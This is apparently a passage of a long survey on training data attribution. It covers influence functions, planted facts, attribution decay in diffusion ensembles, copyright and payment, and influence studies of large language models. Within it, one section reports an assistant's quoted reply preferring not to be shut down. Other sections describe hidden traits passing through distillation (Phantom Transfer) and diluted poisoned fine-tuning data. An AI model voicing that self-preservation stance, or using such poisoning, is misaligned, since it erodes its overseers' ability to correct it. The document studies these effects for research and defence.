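In the function task with one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, their recall fell to below 10% and 45%, respectively. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 35% in the function task, and no gradient-based method exceeded 32% on the sorting rules. The number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because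 the names of the functions and attributes appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one would hardly change the model, so some loss of recall is understandable. But the paper attributes much of the failure to how these methods score a document. They average over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), although only a few may express the fact.

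The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the loss on that token is −log p. The gradient of this loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

If p is the probability the model gives a token, p/(1 − p) is the odds of that token. Once the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the token that states the fact hardly counts. Tokens that the model still finds hard to predict, such as the name of an arbitrary item in a list, count for much more. Influence functions have the same weakness with whole training points, giving little weight to those the model already fits well, and here it affects the tokens within a single document.

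The researchers therefore dropped the factor 1 − p, which leaves the gradient of the negative log-odds, and averaged over only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table gives the recall of a method that just multiplies the training and test gradients, tested with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Gradient | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
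| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all versions of the corpus. The corpus still contained 50 documents per fact in the hardest cases, so repetition alone can't explain why the original scores did so badly.

Without the factor 1 − p, the score no longer follows from the derivation for removing a document, so it needs a separate check against retraining. The researchers checked it on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real-world facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with log-odds. With EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting the top ten tokens added little to the benefit of log-odds on this benchmark. All the invented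 facts had one-token answers, and each model learned only one task, so it is not yet known whether the changes help with long answers.

### Removing a known cause from real text

Invented facts leave no doubt about where the model learned them, but they are unlike most of what a language model learns. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and a second on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. If only the first model had learned the property, they tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. They used models of the same type as GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

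One of the four grammatical properties was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs, but in only 54%, close to guessing, when it was trained without such sentences.

Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and sentences that mentioned just one part if it was rare. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removal sometimes even corrected errors, as when a model trained without sentences about Warsaw no longer confused it with Prague and got the capital of the Czech Republic right. Only 261 facts met the condition that the full model got them right and the model trained without the removed sentences got them wrong.

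The researchers scored each training sentence by taking its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracting its influence on the incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". Lipton called for this kind of contrast in explanations. For two of the grammatical properties, the researchers could not find the right training sentences using only the influence on the correct sentence.

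The best influence method's precision among the ten highest-ranked sentences was 86% for phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". For facts, the best precision was 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 was perfect for "himself", because the word itself identifies the right sentences, but it was worse than the best influence method for facts and for two of the other grammatical properties.

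Many of the sentences that counted as errors were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The model would have to be retrained again, without the sentences that mention only one part, to tell whether they are mistakes or real causes that the answer key omits. Some probably are mistakes. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked high, which the researchers attribute to dividing each gradient by its magnitude, because this gives a single name great weight in a very short text.

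### A trait that the training data do not show

A planted fact is visible in the documents that state it, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In an experiment Anthropic describes, a teacher model with a strong preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and fine-tuning a student model on those numbers increased its preference for owls.

Developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones, which is called distillation. Unwanted traits can spread this way, sometimes even after developers delete the answers that openly display them. One hypothesis in *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* is that the new model learns from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would give them, and takes on that assistant's other traits.

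In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* tested whether attribution can trace a set of planted traits called Phantom Transfer. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, describes the set-up and results. A teacher model was instructed to favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom while it answered ordinary prompts. The training data contained 4,000 of its answers, none of which openly mentioned the favoured subject, and each had a clean counterpart. A student model trained on the teacher's answers still came to favour the subject. Both models were Google's Gemma 3 12B.

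A method called GradDiff produced useful hints without being given the subject in advance. Its labels for the four datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. The labels from a competing method, ActDiff, were less clearly connected to the subjects.

The researchers then used several methods to choose which answers to remove or swap for their clean twins. These included MAGIC, which follows every training step, and an LLM judge, a language model that reads and assesses the answers. Both did well when the researchers already knew the trait. The judge was much less useful when the researchers could replace only 1% of the teacher's answers. SwapMagic, a new method for choosing swaps, did best. Before any swaps, the student mentioned the subject at a rate of 63%.

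| How the researchers chose the answers | Mention rate after replacing 1% of the teacher's answers with clean ones | Mention rate after replacing 50% of clean answers with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| LLM judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Swapping 1% of the answers at random made almost no difference, so SwapMagic and MAGIC must have found answers that contributed unusually strongly to the trait. The last column is a harder test because it starts from clean data, so the chosen answers have to produce the trait by themselves. Half of the teacher's answers were enough to produce it when SwapMagic chose them, but a random half did not produce it at all. The strength of the trait therefore depends on which answers the student sees as well as how many.

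Rosser and colleagues consider a judge good enough when the training documents openly show a behaviour. For hidden traits, their better methods took a lot of computation. They also warned that Phantom Transfer is unrealistically favourable because it makes the effects of changing the data unusually easy to estimate. According to Barlark, their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

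### When simple baselines find the cause too

BM25 compares only words, so it would return the same documents for a model that had never trained on them. If BM25 finds the planted documents, another method's success in finding them is weak evidence that the method detects what the model learned. Distractors make a test more informative because they share words with the question but did not teach the model the answer.

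*DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for language models that covers selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at every task, and simple baselines that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25 did worse than influence functions on this benchmark but better on two others. *DATE-LM* tried to limit how much shared wording helps, which may explain part of the difference.

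Images have simple baselines too. *SAGE* (2026) looks for images that someone has planted to make a classifier mislabel certain pictures. It uses features that a network has learned to compare each image with a few that people have already verified as planted or clean, without calculating influence. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 planted images on average, and in one series of tests it removed fewer than 900 images where an earlier defence removed more than 19,000. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more kinds of objects, it found only 126 of 250, or about half.

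Planted causes also tend to be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers need to plant an effect strong enough to confirm. The four children in the hospital data stood out by a factor of 30 to 40. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of examples may each contribute a little to a prediction, with no clear gap between those that matter and the rest.

Planting the cause makes it possible to evaluate very different methods with the same test. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a background page for a toolkit that evaluates attribution methods, distinguishes methods that estimate the effect of removing training data, add up contributions during training, fit a simpler model, or look for similar examples. The test requires only a ranking of the training data, which all of these methods can produce.

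### Planted examples that are only part of the cause

The planted examples may not be the whole cause of a model's behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that planted examples with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. In one experiment, a model trained only on the planted examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% for prompts like those in the planted examples.

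In this case, removing the clean examples would reduce the behaviour, so an attribution method that ranked them highly would correctly predict the effect of removal. A benchmark that counts only the planted examples as correct would score that ranking as an error.

Recall counts each planted example separately, so it can also give a false impression of how much of the cause a method has found. The examples the method misses may be enough to produce the same prediction. In one test in *TraceGuard* (2026), removing only the planted examples the method detected left an attack on a model working 79% of the time. Removing the missed ones as well reduced this to less than 2%.

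## Exact removal, and outputs that no single training item changes

Retraining an image generator without each artist's work would show how its pictures depend on that artist, but for most generators this takes far too much computation. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT avoided the retraining by building generators from which they can remove any one source after training. A source can be a single image, all the images by one artist, or all the photographs of one person. They described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, and published the final version in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 as "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable". They found that the more data they used, the less any single source changed the pictures. They call this attribution decay and conclude that many generated pictures can't be attributed to any source.

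### A generator with removable parts

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in the current image and subtracting some of it. Dai and Gifford usually trained 22 or 24 diffusion models on different but overlapping slices of the data, and averaged their noise predictions at every step. They call the combination a diffusion ensemble. To remove an artist, they generate the picture again from the same starting noise, using only the models that were not trained on the artist's work.

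This isolates one artist only if the slices are well chosen. If every model trained on artist P were also trained on artist Q, removing Q would remove P too. Dai and Gifford prevent this by giving each source a different code, a row of 0s and 1s with one digit for each model, where a 1 means that the model trains on the source. Every code has the same number of 1s, so P's models could all be among Q's only if the two codes were identical. Every other source therefore keeps at least one model when Q is removed.

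With four models and two 1s in each code, there are six possible codes.

| Source | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing P switches off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 stay on, since model 3 was trained on Q, S and U, and model 4 on R, T and U.

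The number of available codes is the number of ways to choose half of the models. It roughly doubles with each added model, from 6 codes for four models to 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty, so the number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, 19 models are enough, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs 60,001. The ensemble still has to generate a new picture for each removed source. For a single picture and 50,000 sources, this took Dai and Gifford up to a few days.

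Gifford describes the method as exact because it deletes all influence of the removed source. But as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, it leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining would. Removing one source from an ensemble of 22 models switches off about 11 of them, whereas someone who never had the source would have trained all 22 on the remaining data. Switching off half the models also removes some of what the ensemble learned from the other sources. This should normally make the picture change more, so if the picture hardly changes, the removed source probably mattered little. A large change is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from losing what the ensemble learned from the other sources.

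### Checking the method against retraining

Dai and Gifford compared their method with retraining on small datasets. In one test, each source was a whole class of images, such as all the 7s among handwritten digits. When they switched off the models trained on a class, the ensemble generated that class less often, and the drop was about as large as when they retrained without the class.

In another test, each of 384 images was its own source, and the researchers trained 385 models, one on all the images and one without each image. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images whose removal changed the picture most and the eight that looked most like it. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with the ensemble and 283 with retraining. Random lists would share one for about 159. This is indirect evidence that the ensemble and retraining pick the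 same images, since two methods can agree equally often with visual resemblance and still pick different ones.

For a more direct check in the final paper, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and again found attribution decay, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

Dai and Gifford also tried a shortcut that resembles an influence function. They calculated how the picture would respond to a tiny change in each model's weight, then extrapolated to estimate the effect of switching the model off. The two lists overlapped for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, about three times as often as with actual removal. Someone who judged the methods by whether the influential images looked right would therefore have preferred the shortcut, even though it was only meant to approximate actual removal.

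### How the effect of one source shrinks

Dai and Gifford measure how much a picture depends on any single source by removing each source in turn and recording the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. If removing each of three artists separately changes a portrait by 2, 5 and 3 units, its radius is 5. They usually measure change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.

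The final study covered 24 ensembles trained on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. MIT reports that the radius shrank as the dataset grew, following an inverse power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the radius by the same amount. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford extended the trend to 100 million images and predicted a radius of about 7, a difference too small to notice.

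The decay persisted when the researchers kept the removed share of the dataset constant, so it can't be explained only by a single image making up a smaller share of a larger dataset. It also persisted in models that respond to text prompts. In the preprint, the researchers tried four measures of similarity that are closer to human perception than pixel distance, and on two of them the trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the final study, the decay was significant for both pixel differences and differences in meaning, according to MIT.

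One ensemble was trained on 1,336 public-domain artworks by 744 artists. The researchers used it to generate a painted portrait of a man, then generated the portrait again with each artist's work left out in turn. MIT published the original next to more than 200 of these versions, all extremely similar to it.

Some pictures from such a small collection are less stable. Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary by the image-licensing consultant Paul Melcher, describes another picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. The training image most like it was a painting from the 1400s, probably by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and the picture changed considerably when the researchers removed all of Campin's work. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was by Thomas Jones, and that picture stayed essentially the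 same when the researchers removed all of his work.

A radius of exactly zero is rare. Dai and Gifford looked for it in pictures of digits whose pixels could only be black or white, generated by an ensemble with 190 sources. In 14 of 3,731 pictures, removing any one source left every pixel unchanged. The other pictures they call nearly unattributable do change, but by less than a chosen threshold.

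### Does an output with no decisive source have no source?

Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If the same is true of every other piece, he told MIT, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them." This reasoning fits Lewis's description of a cause as "something that makes a difference", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

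Overdetermination is the standard problem for that idea. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a guide for law students, gives the example of two members of a firing squad whose bullets hit a man at the same moment. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so by Dai's reasoning neither shot affected the outcome. Lewis thought such cases are poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about whether each shot is a cause, but people agree that the two shots together caused the death.

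Training data can overdetermine a picture in the same way. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes Dai's view that a model could produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* without any of Hockney's works in its training data, if the data still contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or photographs in which it appears. The painting would then still be a source of the picture, through images that belong to other people. Kaptur likewise notes that when the method removes one file of a famous painting, the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

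According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy explains attribution decay. They suggest that a large dataset contains the features that shape the model's behaviour many times over, so enough remain when one source is removed. If so, deleting duplicates from the data might make pictures easier to attribute.

Small effects can also add up when no training items are redundant. Suppose the brightness of a generated sky is the average brightness of 1,000 training photographs. Removing any one photograph changes the sky by at most about a thousandth of the full range, which is too little to see, but the photographs together determine its brightness. A low radius therefore means that no source had a large effect alone, but fifty or five hundred sources together could still have had one.

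Finding out requires removing several sources together, which the preprint did not do, as its authors acknowledge. The codes make this difficult. In the ensemble with four models, removing P and Q leaves only model 4, and this also removes S, which only models 2 and 3 had seen. Removing P and U leaves no model. A larger ensemble can lose two sources more safely, but the number of surviving models falls quickly as more sources are removed.

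### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose two identical documents state a fact, and training on either is enough for a model to learn it. The model scores 1 if it knows the fact and 0 if it does not. It scores 1 after training on both documents or just one, and 0 after training on neither. The removal effect of each document is therefore zero.

The Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over every order of adding the data, credits each document with 1/2, because whichever is added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing.

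Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure, the degree of responsibility. They start from the observation that someone who votes for the winner of an election seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They define the degree as

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. In a 6–5 vote k is 0, so each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one more vote could change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. For the two documents, k is 1, because removing one makes the fact depend on the other, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

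Here, the smallest set of documents whose removal changes the answer has two members. The next table adds two cases for comparison.

| Documents | Removal effect of each | Shapley credit of each | Responsibility of each | Size of smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Two, the model needs both | −1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Eleven, any six are enough | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 | 6 |

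In all these cases, a document's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set. The Shapley value is the same whether the two documents can replace each other or the model needs both, but the responsibility differs. Responsibilities can add up to more than 1, as in the last row, where they total 11/6, so nobody could use them directly as shares of a payment.

Lawyers have a yes-or-no test for the same problem. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Either document is a sufficient set by itself and is necessary to that set, so both are causes. All eleven documents are causes too, because each belongs to some group of six that would not be sufficient without it. In a large dataset of interchangeable images, the test would count a great many as causes.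 The degree of responsibility for each would be very small, just as each voter's share is 1/501 in an election won by 1,001 votes to 0. For a picture with a tiny counterfactual radius, saying that many images are each slightly responsible seems better than saying that it has no source.

Murata and colleagues reproduced the case of two copies in a working image generator. They added a near-duplicate of the training images for two of its invented characters, then prompted it to draw one of them. An automatic judge recognised the character in 75% of pictures when the generator had all its sources, and in 73% or 76% when it lacked one of the two copies. The judge never recognised the character when both copies were missing, a dependence that a test removing one source at a time would have missed.

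Each copy did affect the generator's loss on the pictures. Removing one copy raised the loss by about 0.005, and removing both raised it by 0.013. A training item can therefore have no effect on the visible result but a real effect on a more sensitive measure.

### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Finding the smallest set by trial and error is impractical even for modest datasets. With 6,920 training examples, testing every pair would mean training nearly 24 million models. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence functions to search for such sets in binary text classifiers.

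The method estimates how much each training example supports the prediction, then collects examples, starting with the most supportive, until their combined estimated effect is large enough to flip the label. A refined version updates the model as if these examples were gone, recalculates their influence and looks for a smaller set among them. This took 2.3 passes on average and often made the sets much smaller. For film-review classifiers based on word counts, the average set shrank from 247 examples to 151.

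The researchers then retrained each classifier without the set to check whether the label flipped. The table gives the results for classifiers that counted words.

| Task | Training examples | Average size of the sets found | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 151 | 78% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 134 | 11% |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | 345 | 91% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 | 60% |
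| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 177 | 91% |

In most of these tasks, the majority of predictions depended on a few hundred training examples or fewer, a small percentage of the data. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate how many examples a prediction depended on, since some confident predictions flipped after the researchers removed only a few.

Sometimes removing one training example was enough to change a prediction. A classifier wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its plot of sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing a negative review from the training data, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have corrected the mistake. One student's essay about a brave cyclist would have received an A if the training data had not included a lower-graded essay about the mood of a memoir. Yang and colleagues suggest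 that the student could use this to contest the grade, by arguing that the memoir essay has nothing to do with their own.

The argument would be less convincing if other sets also flipped the grade. Yang and colleagues warn that several different sets may exist, and that the one the method finds may depend on the seed. The method also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

All the classifiers tested were logistic regressions, for which influence functions work well. In such a model, two copies of a document each have some influence on the probabilities, even when removing either one alone wouldn't change the label, so the method can find both. In a large neural network that fits both copies closely, their estimated influence could be nearly zero, and the method would miss them even though removing both would change the answer.

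### Removing whole groups

Someone who already knows which training images belong together, such as everything in one artistic style, may want to estimate the effect of removing the whole group. Adding up the estimates for individual images is unreliable because their effects interact. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) approximates the removal by unlearning, which means training the finished model a little further so that it forgets the group. It then compares how well the original and altered models account for a generated picture.

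They compared GUDA with models that were each retrained without one group. On CIFAR-10, where the groups were the ten kinds of object, GUDA identified the same most influential group as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 pictures. Choosing the group that looked most similar matched retraining for 66.2%, and the best competing attribution method matched it for 71.6%. GUDA took two hours, while retraining took 208.

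Artistic styles were harder, and GUDA picked the same top style as retraining, out of 16, for 45.6% of pictures. Visual similarity did so for 33.8%, and guessing would be expected to do so for 6%. A payment scheme that rewarded GUDA's top style would still pay the wrong artists more than half the time. GUDA also removes only one group at a time, so two styles that can replace each other may both appear unimportant.

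*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, by the same team at Sony, presents a way to remove any combination of sources exactly. The researchers start with a finished image generator, which they never alter, and train a separate small add-on on each source's images. For each prompt, every source gets a score for how relevant the prompt is to its images, and a fixed rule turns the scores into weights for combining the add-ons. To remove three sources, the researchers leave out their add-ons and apply the rule again. The other add-ons don't need to change, because none of them used the removed data.

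Removing sources this way produces the same pictures as building the system without them from the start. The results matched bit for bit in all 72 removals checked for each of seven versions of the rule. They no longer matched when a selector trained on all the sources set the weights, because the selector still depended on the removed data.

The pictures were also good enough to be useful. When the prompt asked for a particular character in a setting that suited one of the artists, 64% of the best version's pictures showed both the character and a suitable artist's style, compared with 21% for a single add-on trained on all the sources together.

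However, the exact guarantee does not cover the images that trained the underlying generator, which probably shape most of its output. The method also does not work on an ordinary model that has already been trained. The test had nine sources, all artificial images of invented characters or in the styles of invented artists, so it does not show how well the system would work with thousands of real portfolios.

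### Claims to copyright

Dai and Gifford's results could help a company accused of copying. The preprint suggests that unattributable pictures may escape existing copyright standards, because the model did not need access to any given training image to produce them. In court, a company could remove the disputed image and show that the output stays the same. Kaptur describes how a company could also do this in advance, by generating many pictures and keeping only those with a small counterfactual radius. Gifford told MIT that companies need to build their models this way to show that their outputs are not derived from particular people's work. He regards the models as creative and thinks the findings raise questions about fair use and how authors should be paid.

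Dai acknowledged a problem with this defence, telling Yavuz that if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." He also said that if every artist sued together, the company would have to remove all the art, and there would be no model. Yavuz adds that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, even if no output can be traced to anyone.

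The defence also seems to rely on removing a single image file, but an artist who claims that a model copied a painting means the work itself. To show that the model could have produced the picture without access to the painting, the company would have to remove the whole group of reproductions and close imitations. Dai and Gifford removed all the images by one artist in some tests, but that still leaves other people's versions of the artist's work in the data.

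Resemblance is weak evidence that a model copied an artist's work. Dai and Gifford measured how often the training image most similar to a generated picture was not the one whose removal affected it, and Kaptur reports that this rate approached 100% for the largest datasets. Melcher advises artists to stop relying on side-by-side comparisons. But the measurement uses the effect of removing a single source as its ground truth. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the measurement would count the resemblance as misleading even though the model copied the photograph.

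Attribution can still work for outputs that are plainly copies. Kaptur cites a rate of about one near-copy per million pictures for commercial generators. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would let courts determine whether a similarity is due to copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. The largest dataset in the study had fewer than 163,000 images, while commercial generators train on around a billion, so the conclusion about them extrapolates the trend. It is still unknown whether the same decay occurs in large language models.

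Authors can also argue that generated works damage the market for theirs, and this argument does not require tracing any output to their work. Kaptur describes two American rulings from June 2025 in which the judges disagreed about the argument. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected it because copyright does not protect authors from competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that such damage will often decide the case, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or gathered evidence for it.

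### Paying for training data

A scheme that paid artists by removal effect would pay almost nobody when the dataset is large, and it would pay less to artists whose work others imitate, since the imitations can replace the originals. Paying by Shapley value would distribute the whole amount, but each imitator would still receive part of it.

The design of the model can also shift the credit. Murata and colleagues calculated Shapley values for two artists who covered the same subject, while varying the rule that divided the weight between them. When the rule gave the artists equal weight, they received the same credit on average. As the rule increasingly favoured the artist with the higher relevance score, more credit went to that artist on average, up to a point, even though neither artist's work had changed. The researchers present this as a choice for the platform, but a platform that also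 pays the artists would then be deciding how much each one earns.

Existing attribution methods for ordinary diffusion models are not ready for such schemes either. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that these methods are not reliable or robust enough to use in practice. Melcher concludes that anyone who wants to pay for training data has to keep records of it before training begins, including what the company licensed and what it took. Such records would support payment for supplying data, regardless of what the model later produces.

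Another option is to credit the documents that a model retrieves while answering. Creative Commons describes Pleias-RAG, a family of small language models designed to answer only from retrieved documents and to quote them, although the quotations may not match the originals perfectly. A reader can trace a quotation to its author without working out how different training data would have changed the answer, but authors whose work appears only in the training data get no credit.

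## What attribution has found in large language models

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so nobody retrains one to find out why it gave a particular answer. Instead, researchers estimate how much many training documents influenced the answer, rank them, and read those at the top. When researchers add planted images or invented facts to the training data, they know which examples should rank first. Without such examples, they have to interpret the ranking, and they can misread it even when the estimates are right.

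### Searching the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with at most about 300 million parameters. That year Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

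Each query was a prompt with a completion. In one, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. A training passage's influence was the estimated change in the log-probability of the whole completion if training had included one more copy of the passage. An influence of 1 means the extra copy would make the completion about 2.7 times as probable.

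Many of the completions came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, which had only been pretrained. The scores are therefore evidence about why a pretrained model might produce such a reply at all, not about why the assistant preferred it to another.

Calculating a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would take as much computation as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was a keyword search that kept the 10,000 passages sharing the most distinctive words with the query. The other was to calculate each passage's gradient once and compare it with dozens of queries at the same time, after compressing the query gradients to fit in memory. With the second method they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, but this was only a fraction of the data, so they probably missed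 some passages with more influence than those they found.

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training passages, but no single passage dominated. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that a passage makes the completion only about 11% more probable. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these replies from many passages together.

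Famous quotations showed that the method can find plain copying. When the completion came from the Gettysburg Address or the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 highest-scoring passages all contained nearly the same text. The researchers found no clear case of such copying in the assistant's ordinary replies. However, a passage can contain the answer word for word and still have a low score. The top passage for the Tolstoy quotation scored only 0.009, against 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address, perhaps because Tolstoy's sentence appeared so often in the training data that one more copy would hardly matter.

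### More abstract influences in larger models

For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages for the shutdown query shared short strings of words with it, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One, for example, was about the Anglican church in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

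A maths problem about a girl selling clips to her friends showed the same contrast. One of the top-ranked training passages for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips on a lift, while one for the largest model was a worked sum about how many friends four girls have.

These comparisons depend on which passages the researchers chose to show. They usually skipped passages whose influence came from just a few words, because these often looked irrelevant, and they did not know whether the influence was real or an error. In a test that depended less on judgement, they took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and recalculated their influence after translating the queries into Korean and Turkish. After translation, the influence almost disappeared in the smallest model, but it grew with model size.

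### Sensitivity to word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the passages with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To investigate, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and calculated how much various sentences would influence it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the influence. Deleting the rest of that sentence then made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

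Translation followed the same pattern. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for a query that translated English into Mandarin. When the Mandarin came first, the score fell to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

The researchers suggest that a network represents the words it has read in its lower layers and works out the words it will predict in its upper layers. If so, learning to predict a name after reading about an office would not help it predict the office after reading the name. But they did not train a model on the invented sentences. They only calculated influence, which describes small changes to a finished model, and full training might let a model transfer a fact from one order to the other in ways the formula doesn't capture.

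### Procedures for reasoning, answers for facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied whether models solve simple maths problems by retrieving answers or by applying a method. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation.

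They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these were in documents further down the ranking. The documents found near the top showed a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

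A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Similar wording might have caused the correlation between slope questions, so the researchers repeated the calculation with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

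"The model learned from documents that show how to calculate a slope" is a better explanation than most rankings provide, because it covers many predictions and suggests that the model can handle new numbers. But the 5 million documents were only a sample, which might have missed rare, influential documents containing the answers, although Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Contrary to their expectations, the larger model's influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. They thought noise might be responsible, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

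They checked the method by retraining models, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated this without 2,000 of them. Accuracy was 57% when the removed examples were random, 43% when they were selected with TracIn, and 38% when they were selected with EK-FAC. This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find fine-tuning examples that affect accuracy. But the conclusion about procedures depends on the ranking of pretraining documents, which they did not test by retraining.

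### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer

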